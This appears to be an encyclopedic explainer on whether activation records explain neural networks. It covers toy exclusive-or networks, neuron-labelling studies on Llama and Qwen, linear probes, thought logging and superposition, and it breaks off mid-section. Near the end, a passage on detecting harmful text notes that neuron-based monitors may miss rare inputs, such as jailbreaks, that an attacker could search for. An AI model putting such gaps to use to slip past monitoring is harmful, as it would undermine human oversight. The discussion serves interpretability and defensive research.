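# Whether recording and tracing a neural network's activity explains its reasoning, and the limits of neuron-by-neuron explanation

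## What a complete record of a neural network contains

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Programmers write the general form of the calculation, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts the numbers in it, example after example, until the outputs are good enough. Large language models such as Meta's Llama are neural networks that predict the next piece of text.

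A neural network runs on ordinary computer hardware, so anyone with a copy can save every number it computes on the way to an answer. With much conventional software, reading a log of every step is enough to find out why the program made a decision. The rules of a symbolic program may be written in its source code, and *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) points out that an observer with enough expertise and access can read them there. A neural network contains no such list of rules. Mechanistic interpretability, the research field that tries to explain networks by their internal workings, exists because of this difference.

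### Stored numbers and computed numbers

A complete record of a neural network contains its weights and its activations. A weight, or parameter, is a number set by training that determines how strongly one part of the network affects another, and it stays the same for every input. An activation is a number the network computes while processing a particular input. In the 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the contents of the computer's memory while that program runs.

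The basic unit is the neuron. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next.

Language models use a design called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, or list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer updates this vector in two steps. Attention first moves information between text positions, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each position separately through thousands of neurons. Each step adds its result to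 the vector, so at any depth the vector equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into logits, one score for each token that could come next.

One neuron's part in this takes two lines to write down, and Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, do so. The neuron has a list of input weights w, and its activation is

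a = σ(w · x)

where x is the residual stream after a rescaling step, the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing, and σ is ReLU or a smoother relative of it. The neuron also has an output vector v, which training has fixed, and it adds a times v to the residual stream. With an activation of 3 the stream gains three times v, and with an activation of 0 it gains nothing. The direction of v is the same for every text the model will ever process; only the amount varies. An MLP block as a whole adds a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ and so on through all its neurons.

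### Exclusive-or by hand

Exclusive-or is a function of two inputs, each 0 or 1, whose value is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. Two hidden neurons (neurons between input and output) are enough to compute it:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), y = h1 − 2h2

So are these two, wired differently:

g1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), g2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), y = g1 + g2

Only four inputs exist, so a table of four rows logs everything either network can do with them.

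| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y = h1 − 2h2 | g1 | g2 | y = g1 + g2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The proposal works for networks this small. The table shows that h1 counts the ones and that h2 is active only when both inputs are 1, so the first network counts, then subtracts a correction when the count reaches two. In the second network, g1 is active when only x1 is on, g2 is active when only x2 is on, and the output passes on whichever is active. The two networks give the same output for every input in the table but compute it differently. The h columns are identical for (0,1) and (1,0), so the first network's hidden units don't preserve which input was on, while the second network's do. When both inputs are one half, which is outside the table, the first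 network gives 1 and the second gives 0.

Neither hidden neuron in the first network computes exclusive-or by itself. h1 reaches its highest value on an input whose correct answer is 0, and h2 is active only on that input. The rule depends on both neurons and the output weights, 1 and −2. Changing the −2 to −1 leaves every hidden activation the same, but the output column becomes 0, 1, 1, 1, which is the ordinary "or". A reader with only a log of the hidden activations therefore could not tell which of the two functions the network computes. Olah makes the general point about computer programs that a variable gets its meaning from what later operations do with it.

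### The same log for a language model

Llama 3.1 8B is a small language model by current standards, and researchers often use it because Meta published its weights. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, which gives 458,752 neuron activations per token. (These neurons are slightly more complex than the formula above, since each activation is the product of two numbers computed from the residual stream.) The model has about 8 billion weights, about 5.6 billion of them in the MLP blocks.

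*Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025), a study that used the same model, lists 16-bit numbers and a maximum of 131,072 text positions in its configuration table. At two bytes each, the neuron activations take up a little under one megabyte per token. A text of the maximum length produces 60 billion of them, about 120 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop's drive. A record of attention is larger. Each layer has 32 attention heads, units that work in parallel, and each head computes a number for every pairing of a position with itself or an earlier position. For the longest text, that adds up to nearly 9 trillion numbers.

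Storing the activation log is only a nuisance, and anyone who has the weights and the text can recompute it. The larger problem is that its entries have no labels. Olah describes a similar problem in reverse-engineering a program from its memory, where variables have no names and it may be unclear which stretches of memory form a single variable. A reader of the log has to work out what the entries represent and which ones belong together, for hundreds of thousands of entries per token. This would be easier if each neuron stood for one thing, but some respond to several apparently unrelated things, and researchers dispute how common these "polysemantic" neurons are.

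### One branch or many sums

Reading the log is a good way to understand a decision tree's verdict. A tree for loan applications might first test whether income exceeds some amount, then test existing debt if it does or savings if it does not, and continue until it reaches a verdict. The log of one application is a short path containing exactly the tests that contributed to the verdict. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) names decision trees as a typical example of the small models that earlier researchers built to be interpretable from the start.

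A network gives no such path. On the input (1,1), the first exclusive-or network outputs 0 because contributions of 2 and −2 cancel. In a language model, every layer adds thousands of such contributions to the residual stream, some raising a given token's score and others lowering it. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) compared the token that each MLP block scored highest on its own with the token that the running sum scored highest before and after the block's addition. The block's top token often differed from the sum's. When the addition changed the sum's top token, the new one was usually a compromise, a third token that neither the block nor the earlier sum had scored highest.

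Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) prove in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* that a network can be converted exactly into a decision tree if its neurons use ReLU or another function made of straight pieces. For a given input, each ReLU neuron is either on or off. Once that pattern is known, the network's output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The tree therefore tests one neuron per level, and each complete pattern gets its own path.

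The first exclusive-or network can be written as a small decision tree. The first test is whether x1 + x2 is above 0. If it isn't, the output is 0. If it is, the second test is whether x1 + x2 is above 1. If it isn't, the output is x1 + x2, and otherwise it is 2 − x1 − x2. The tree has only three leaves because h2 can never be on while h1 is off.

A ReLU network can be rewritten as a decision tree that performs exactly the same calculation, but the tree becomes harder to understand as the network grows, because the number of possible patterns of active and inactive neurons doubles with each added neuron. A network with 14,336 neurons, as many as one MLP block of Llama 3.1 8B, would have up to 2 to the power 14,336 patterns, a number 4,316 digits long. Many patterns would never occur, and a single input follows only one path through the tree. However, that path consists of 14,336 tests, each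 on a weighted mixture of all the inputs rather than a simple condition such as "is the income above this amount". Monke and colleagues concede that such trees may be too complex to understand and reduce them to scores for how much each input mattered.

Experiments can test how many of the terms in these sums matter. The input to any neuron is a sum over all earlier components, so Knittel and Pfister could rank the terms and replace all but the top few percent with their average values. They did this in GPT-2 models and one small Qwen model, none above 1.5 billion parameters. With 5 percent of the terms left intact, the result still separated active from inactive neurons well in most layers (above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). That is far fewer terms than the wiring suggests, but it can still be a large number. A neuron in the last layer of the smallest GPT-2 has more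 than 42,000 components before it, and 5 percent of those is over 2,000. The number can be much smaller for a narrow enough behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B carry nearly all of the model's preference for verbs that agree with their subjects.

### Four meanings of "understanding"

Whether a complete record explains a network depends on what one wants from an explanation, and people want at least four things.

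Reproducing a neural network's computation is the easiest form of explanation, since it requires only the weights and the input, but hardly anyone finds it satisfying. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that researchers can inspect every part of an image classifier, and in that sense have a complete description of it, yet cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights and the elementary operations. Neuroscientists had already raised the same problem in a thought experiment. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) supposes that experimenters know every connection in a network, the dynamics of every neuron, the learning rule and the entire history of training. It then asks what it would take to say that they understood the network, and whether far fewer measurements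 would have been enough.

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it. Running a second copy of the network would also predict its behaviour, so knowledge of the mechanisms helps with prediction only if it is quicker to use or covers inputs that nobody has tried. Good predictions can also rest on a wrong account. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* gives the example of a network that sorts cats from dogs and conforms equally to the rules "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat". The two rules predict the same answers on ordinary photographs but different answers for a cat with folded ears.

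A third aim is to find causes by asking what would have happened if some part of the network had been different. Setting h2 to zero in the first exclusive-or network, an intervention researchers call ablation, changes the output for (1,1) from 0 to 2 and leaves the other three outputs unchanged. Setting g1 to zero in the second network changes only the output for (1,0). Interventions can therefore distinguish two networks that give the same outputs on all four inputs.

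The most ambitious aim is to state the algorithm. This was easy for the two hand-made networks because whoever writes the formulas knows their purpose. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tried it on a network that had learned exclusive-or by training. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to check every possibility. They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that carry out the behaviour by themselves, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then listed the ways of reading each circuit's neurons as logic gates that agreed with the activations, and found an average of about 536 per circuit. They also worked in the opposite direction, writing down two different algorithms for exclusive-or and searching for places in the network that responded to interventions just as the algorithm's steps would. Both algorithms fitted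 perfectly, in a total of 159 placements.

As the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, up to four functions, which offers some hope for models that use each neuron for many tasks. These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues leave open whether the problem persists in language models, though they put the burden of proof on anyone who expects it to disappear. They are also open to giving up the search for a single true algorithm and settling for explanations that allow prediction and control, though such explanations would not show which algorithm the network "really" runs.

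A deeper disagreement is whether what large networks do can be stated as an algorithm at all. Lillicrap and Kording tie understanding to compression. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough never to lose. Go has no known short recipe, and any handful of rules leaves out most of the skill. Much of what a capable network has learned is like what people know about balloons (rubber or foil, popular with clowns, red in a famous song), in that no principle generates the facts. On this view, researchers should study the training procedure, which is compact and intelligible. Olah agrees that networks are enormous but draws a different conclusion. A compiled operating system is enormous too, and engineers can often understand one piece by piece, provided it divides into pieces that are meaningful on their own. An explanation of this kind is unlikely to be short. The two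 positions are closer than they look because they use different standards for understanding, and a very long explanation in intelligible pieces would meet Olah's but not Lillicrap and Kording's. Whether networks divide into such pieces has to be settled by experiment.

### Thought logging

When people ask why a system did something, the log they have in mind is different from a table of activations. The philosopher David Chalmers describes such a log in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He proposes "thought logging", in which a second system takes in the computational facts about an AI system and outputs a running list of its propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. In his sample log, a chess program has the goal of winning the game, judges with a confidence of 0.8 that a certain queen move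 will win, acquires the goal of making that move, and makes it.

A complete record needs whole propositions because a list of active concepts doesn't show how the concepts are combined. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The record also needs the system's attitude to each proposition, since believing that a war has broken out is very different from having a war as a goal. Chalmers adds two extensions. Reason logging would link each attitude to the earlier attitudes that played a substantial role in forming it, and mechanism logging would record which internal mechanisms were responsible. With attitudes, reasons and mechanisms all logged, a reader could follow a decision from its grounds to the action and check each step against the activations. No such record exists yet, and the logs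 that some laws require of deployed systems record events during use instead.

He gives several reasons why a full thought log may be impossible. A system may have infinitely many attitudes, because one that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. The remedy is to log only the currently active attitudes, or only the most significant ones. Another reason is that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. If an attitude depended on a fact of that sort, no logger could be sure of recording it.

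The practical obstacle is the lack of a complete theory of what gives an internal state its content. Existing theories mostly rely on two ideas. A state may represent cats because it occurs when cats are present, or because of its effects, such as talk of cats. The first idea works well for perception but poorly for abstractions like democracy. The second handles abstractions better but often leaves the content indeterminate. Many philosophers also hold that content depends partly on the system's surroundings. If so, even a perfect internal record would need to be supplemented with information about those surroundings. Chalmers thinks partial theories are achievable for some systems and some attitudes, and expects the work to take decades.

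He argues that a record of a system's beliefs and goals is useful even though the computational facts already determine everything the system will do. He grants that a computational explanation will often predict better, but it would be hard for people to follow, miss generalisations and leave out why the system acted. For those who doubt that machines have beliefs, he offers a weaker notion, in which a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal. A log can include these states without assuming that the thermostat has a mind.

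Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, take a first step towards such a log. They treat a neuron's activation on each sample input as how strongly the neuron counts in favour of that sample being the actual input. From these strengths they calculate how far the neuron should raise or lower the odds of any proposition about the input, scored as half the logarithm of the ratio of the new odds to the old. They combine neurons by adding their activations. In a network that reads handwritten digits, they took the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against the correct digit and reversed their activations. For nine of the ten digits, the network's answer changed from correct to wrong every time. Making it give a chosen wrong digit was harder, working in roughly 60 percent of attempts for seven digits and less predictably for the other three.

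The method can be applied to the exclusive-or networks, with all four inputs equally likely and the proposition "exactly one input is on". In the second network, g1 and g2 each score +0.31 and together score +0.5, the same as the output, so each neuron is a reason for the answer and together they are a stronger one. In the first network, h1 scores −0.22 and h2 scores −0.31, so both count against the proposition, and as a group they score −0.68. The output still scores +0.5 because the network multiplies h2 by −2 before adding, while the group score sums the activations without that weight.

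## Recording studies: what single neurons respond to

The oldest way to label the entries in an activation log is to run many inputs through the network, collect the ones that activate a particular neuron most strongly, and name what they have in common. Researchers call these inputs top-activating examples. The method involves only observation, much like recording from a cell in an animal's brain while showing the animal pictures.

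Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, did this for every MLP neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Their inputs were short passages from a million chatbot conversations and from 10 billion tokens of web text. For one neuron, the top passages included a request for code to run a reinforcement-learning algorithm, advice on tuning a different one, and a sentence, apparently from a research abstract, about a third algorithm. A human annotator described the neuron as responding to terms related to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards. An automatic labeller gave nearly the same description.

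Neurons in this model can also have negative activations. A neuron's activation is SiLU(w₁ · x) × (w₂ · x), where x is again the rescaled residual stream and SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU. The first factor acts as a gate that stays close to zero unless w₁ · x is positive, while the second can have either sign. A negative activation subtracts the neuron's output vector from the residual stream, so Choi and colleagues collected separate passages for each sign, or "pole". The two sets are often related. For example, one neuron had its most negative activations on passages about Portland, Washington State and Puget Sound, and its most positive on passages about the eastern Sierra and East Coast beers and on a timestamp in US Eastern time.

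The method had early successes. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2012 to 2021 that found neurons closely aligned with recognisable concepts. In the first, researchers at Google and Stanford trained a network on unlabelled frames from YouTube videos and found a neuron that responded to cat faces. In 2017 an OpenAI team found a single unit in a text model that tracked whether a product review was favourable. The 2021 study described a neuron that responded to pictures of spiders, to Spider-Man and to the written word "spider".

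### Neurons with unrelated examples

Other neurons were harder to name because they responded to unrelated things. In the best-known case, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to name. In a small model with a single layer, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. When Anthropic researchers rated that model's neurons in 2023, the median score was 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron.

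Neurons like these undermine attempts to explain a decision one neuron at a time. If a neuron has four unrelated meanings, a high activation in the log could indicate any of them, and a chain of ten such neurons has more than a million (4^10) possible readings. The leading explanation for these multiple meanings was superposition, the idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting features overlap. If so, studying single neurons more closely would not resolve the ambiguity.

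Labels could also depend on the text that researchers used. Bolukbasi and colleagues reported this in 2021 for BERT, a language model from Google, and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists it among the reasons the field gave up on neurons. The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly in one collection of text would suggest one simple concept, and those in another collection would suggest a different one. The same thing can happen in the first exclusive-or network, where h1 counts how many inputs are on. A researcher whose dataset never had x2 on would label h1 "x1 is on", and one whose dataset never had x1 on would label it "x2 is on", because each label would fit every example in that researcher's dataset.

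### Scoring a description

Until 2023, people mostly wrote such labels by hand and judged them by eye. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated both steps that year. They showed GPT-4 the top passages for a neuron in the model GPT-2, with an activation from 0 to 10 beside each token, and asked it to describe the neuron. GPT-4 then received only the description and some new passages, and predicted the activation at every token. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a useless description. Few neurons scored well. Nick Cammarata, who started the project, says about 1.7 percent counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

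A neuron may score low because it has no simple description, because the explaining model missed that description, or because the predicting model misapplied a good one. Choi and colleagues kept the method and improved its parts, and their results give some idea of how much the second cause matters. They generated five descriptions of one neuron and scored each. "Specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a description that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. When they generated 25 candidates per neuron and kept the best, the average score was 0.61 on a sample of neurons that people had also described, compared with 0.55 for the human descriptions. Poor descriptions therefore probably caused some of the failure in 2023, though the two projects used different models and their scores aren't strictly comparable.

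The score also favours broad descriptions. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, point out that if a neuron responds to the word "stop" only in certain contexts, a simulator that marks every "stop" can still get a high correlation. This happens because of how the test passages are chosen. Choi and colleagues' version uses 20 top-activating passages and 5 random ones for each neuron. Suppose these passages have 100 tokens in all, 10 of them "stop", and the neuron is active on 8 of those. Marking all ten gives a correlation of 0.88. Now suppose 10,000 tokens of ordinary text contain 100 instances of "stop", and the neuron is again active on 8. The same description gives 0.28. The random passages are meant to penalise vague descriptions, but five of them will seldom include instances of "stop" that don't activate the neuron.

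### Linear probes

To build a linear probe, a researcher starts with a concept rather than a neuron, such as whether a sentence is true, and looks for any combination of activations that indicates it. The probe computes u · x + b, where x is a list of activations, and outputs yes if the result is above zero. Training on labelled examples sets the weights u and the constant b. If the probe then works on new examples, the activations contain information about the concept that a weighted sum can extract, whether or not any single neuron represents it.

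A probe needs to be tested on new examples because it has so many weights to adjust. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers per token. A linear probe can divide 4,097 points in a space of that size in any way, unless the points are specially arranged. It can therefore fit that many examples perfectly even if the labels were assigned by coin toss.

Even a probe that passes this test doesn't show that the network uses the information. In the second exclusive-or network, the probe g1 − g2 gives 1 when only x1 is on and −1 when only x2 is on, so it identifies which input is on. The network's output, g1 + g2, is 1 in both cases. Swapping the values of g1 and g2 would reverse the probe's sign but leave the output unchanged. The information is in the hidden layer because of how that layer computes exclusive-or, and the final sum removes it. Researchers can tell whether a network uses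 information in its activations only by changing those activations and observing the output.

### The case for single neurons in 2026

Cammarata helped establish the older view through the OpenAI project and as a co-author of an influential 2020 paper on polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1. He withdrew much of that view in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes itself as a working hypothesis. Its central estimate is that about 90 percent of neuron poles in Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

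Part of the change has to do with the networks. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but when Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary later improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same, between 99 and 100 percent of them were. Part of the change also has to do with the tools. A language-model neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated functions as well, because the tool looked only at the text before each token and missed that the neuron was often active where the next word was "boat".

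Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate depends heavily on what counts as one job. The neuron for west and east, for example, has one job per pole but arguably two in total. If 90 percent of poles had a single job, and a neuron's two poles were independent in this respect, both poles would have a single job in only 81 percent of neurons.

Whether a neuron's responses are related is harder to judge. Cammarata traces much of the apparent disorder to "recursive generalisation", in which new responses develop from a neuron's existing ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who watched this happen would see one function that had expanded, but someone who saw only the final examples might see two. This history matters for a theory of how networks learn because it suggests that concepts do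 not share neurons at random. It is less useful for reading a log, because the neuron's activation doesn't show which of these patterns the text contained.

The result also depends on the weakest activation the auditor counts. The *Titanic* neuron's weaker activations include sea voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. The effect of a percentile cut-off varies greatly with how often a neuron is active. If a neuron is almost inactive on 999 tokens out of 1,000, its top 3 percent consists mostly of faint activations, and examples from that range will seem unrelated. A cut-off at half the neuron's highest activation would leave only the clear cases. Cammarata opposes standardising the choice across neurons, which may be sensible for understanding each one but makes the 90 percent figure hard for others to reproduce. In small samples examined more closely, and only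 for strong activations, about 97 percent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a critical reply posted on the forum LessWrong in late November, announces a labelling study to test the 90 percent figure. Until someone publishes such a study, the number is best taken as one experienced researcher's estimate.

### Testing written descriptions

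Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, made a version of the argument that is easier to check. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer has many alternative MLP blocks ("experts") and a router that sends each token to a few of them. AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and described them in ordinary language, and other tests measured what the descriptions were useful for.

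Given a description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. That is a large improvement on 2023, but random text is easy to rule out. It rarely mentions Colorado, so a judge could recognise the passages that activate a Colorado neuron from a description as loose as "places in the United States". EleutherAI makes a similar observation about this kind of test, which it calls detection and considers easier than predicting an activation for every token. Finding the limits of a description would require passages on related subjects, such as Wyoming or skiing, where the neuron might or might not be active.

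A judge with 95 percent accuracy can still be wrong most of the times it predicts, from the description, that a neuron is strongly active. If the neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5 percent of both the active and the inactive passages, it will make about 50 false predictions of strong activity for every correct one.

A vague description is much less likely to pass the second test. Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse. They then put in activations that a simulator had predicted, token by token, from the description alone. This reversed 73 percent of the recoverable damage. Because the test measures the neuron's effect on the model, a description that fits the passages but gets the activation strengths wrong scores lower. However, the test covers only high activations, and Tigges and colleagues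 report that their descriptions were more precise for stronger activations.

They argue for concentrating on strong activations because weak ones have little effect on the model's predictions. Zeroing the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' activations on each token raised the model's average prediction error by only 2.9 percent. But a small average increase can hide a large effect on a few unusual texts. Choi and colleagues, who also based their descriptions on top passages, sometimes found that a behaviour they were trying to explain depended on neurons whose activations were outside the range the descriptions covered.

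Tigges and colleagues count a neuron's roles differently. They say it has one role if the same earlier components drive it and the same later components use it, even if the texts that activate it look unrelated to a reader. They traced these connections and grouped them into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one with far larger effects than the others. Their Colorado neuron, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. This criterion is better than a judge's sense of similarity because it bases the count on what the network computes. They still accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

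It is uncertain how far the results extend to other models. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai measured selectivity, meaning whether a neuron's strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. Neurons in the experts looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent to them. They looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm instead of the router, so much of the selectivity in those models comes from sorting the text before it reaches the neuron. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, and warns that the result could differ there because that model's routing depends much less on which token it receives.

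*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found supporting evidence in a conventional model, Google's Gemma 3 4B. A transcoder is a second network trained to imitate an MLP block using features that are mostly inactive. Earlier studies had scored such features as easier to interpret than neurons. In this comparison, the strongest neuron activations were about as interpretable as the transcoder's, and many of the transcoder's features were copies of single neurons. But the transcoder also represented many interpretable concepts that no single neuron matched, so even a full set of good neuron labels might leave out some of the model's concepts.

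### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

All of these studies begin with the texts on which a neuron is active. Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, start from the other end and ask what the neuron contributes when it is. A neuron with activation a adds a times its output vector v, which changes the logit of a token t by roughly

a × (v · uₜ)

where uₜ is the vector from which the model calculates that token's logit. (This leaves out the final rescaling and anything that later layers do with the addition.) Ranking all tokens by v · uₜ shows which ones the neuron directly promotes or suppresses. For a neuron that acts through negative activations, the ranking has to be read from the bottom. If v · uₜ is −0.5 for some token and the activation is −4, the token gains 2.

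Shone and Dunlap's main example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. It is active when the prompt concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and also when the prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model's output toward "John", though its inputs alone make it look like a textbook polysemantic neuron. Choi and colleagues' method describes a neuron using only the text on which it is active, so its description of this one does not mention John.

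An output vector could still promote several unrelated concepts at once, but Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron did this with two unrelated concepts in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This answers an older objection that representations change so much with depth that a label from one layer would be useless in the next. They largely accept a third objection, that facts are spread over many neurons, but argue that the neurons involved are readable.

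The 1 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent count different things, so the first does not correct the second. Cammarata classified neuron poles by everything they respond to, while Shone and Dunlap classified single contributions. A neuron that served two unrelated purposes would pass Shone and Dunlap's test every time, provided that it never served both at once. The "John" example also shows how much an output label leaves out. The log shows that this neuron helped the model write the name, but someone would still have to look at the neuron's inputs to find out whether the model was dealing with passwords or with the New Testament.

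Reading outputs can also be done without any text, which removes the dependence on a dataset that Bolukbasi and colleagues found. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, work from the weights alone. They noticed that when a neuron represents one coherent concept, comparing its weights with every token in the vocabulary gives a few very high scores and many near zero. Kurtosis measures this pattern. It is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If 10 tokens out of 128,000 score 1 and the rest score 0, the kurtosis is about 12,800. Because some neurons mix several concepts, their method rotates a neuron's weights in search of directions with high kurtosis, to separate those concepts.

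### Harmful text and unusual text

One reason to label neurons is to detect when a model is processing something dangerous. In the companion study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons by their top passages, automatic descriptions and output vectors, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The labels are thus good enough to find useful neurons without any training.

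A detector has to work on text that nobody anticipated, and this is the basis of an objection from testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another LessWrong post. People wanted to look inside networks in the first place because models do unexpected things in unfamiliar situations. An audit on ordinary text mostly measures how well neurons can be described in familiar ones. The post lists kinds of text on which it would like to see the results repeated:

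- patterns invented for the occasion, which the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- gibberish
- "glitch" tokens, which set off bizarre output
- documents that developers gave special emphasis late in training, such as system prompts
- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards

It also proposes a simple standard, which is whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour any better than reading the prompt does.

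A larger dataset would help only up to a point. If an auditor goes through 10 billion tokens and never sees a neuron respond to a certain kind of input, such inputs could still occur up to three times in every 10 billion tokens, by the usual statistical bound (95 percent confidence, with independent samples). A service that handled a trillion tokens a day could then process up to 300 of them daily, and an attacker searching for them could produce as many as he liked.

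Tigges and colleagues did test some text from outside their dataset. A model given a neuron's description wrote passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture what drives those neurons, but weaker evidence that nothing else drives them. If a neuron is described as responding to Colorado, a passage written to match that description would not reveal a second trigger that the description had missed.

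## Mathematical models of how concepts share neurons

In the 1980s, researchers already doubted that each concept would have its own neuron. Geoffrey Hinton and others developed the idea of distributed representation, in which a network represents a concept as a pattern of activity across many neurons and each neuron takes part in many patterns. Arora and colleagues credit Paul Smolensky (1986) with the related point that a network's concepts need not align with its individual neurons.

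Superposition is the claim that a layer of neurons represents more concepts than it has dimensions, with one dimension per neuron. People often confuse it with the claims that a concept uses many neurons and that a neuron helps represent many concepts, but both of these can be true without superposition.

Suppose a layer of two neurons represents French text as (0.7, 0.7) and legal text as (−0.7, 0.7). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but the two directions are at right angles, so a later layer can separate the concepts perfectly by rotating them back onto the axes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), therefore defines superposition by the overlap between feature directions, regardless of how individual neurons respond. It also requires that a single decoder can recover every feature's value to within a stated error.

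A neuron can also respond to several concepts because doing so improves the network's predictions. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) consider one on-off neuron and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, which never occur together and are each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but otherwise faces three equally likely tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, there are always two equally likely tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. This is not superposition, because later parts of the network cannot distinguish A from B.

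### Two features on one neuron

The smallest case of superposition stores two features in one number. Let f₁ and f₂ each independently be 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and store them as h = f₁ − f₂. A later layer reads the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Both readings are correct unless both features are on, when h is 0 and both seem absent. The total squared error therefore averages 2p². Storing only f₁ and always reading f₂ as 0 gives an average error of p. If each feature is on 1 percent of the time, sharing cuts the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

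Shi and colleagues show that without the ReLU, the best weighted readout of h accounts for only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

This case matters for the audits of language-model neurons, which count a neuron's positive and negative poles separately. If every neuron in a layer stored two unrelated concepts, one at each pole, the layer would hold twice as many concepts as neurons, but each pole would represent only one concept.

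### Three features in two dimensions

Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

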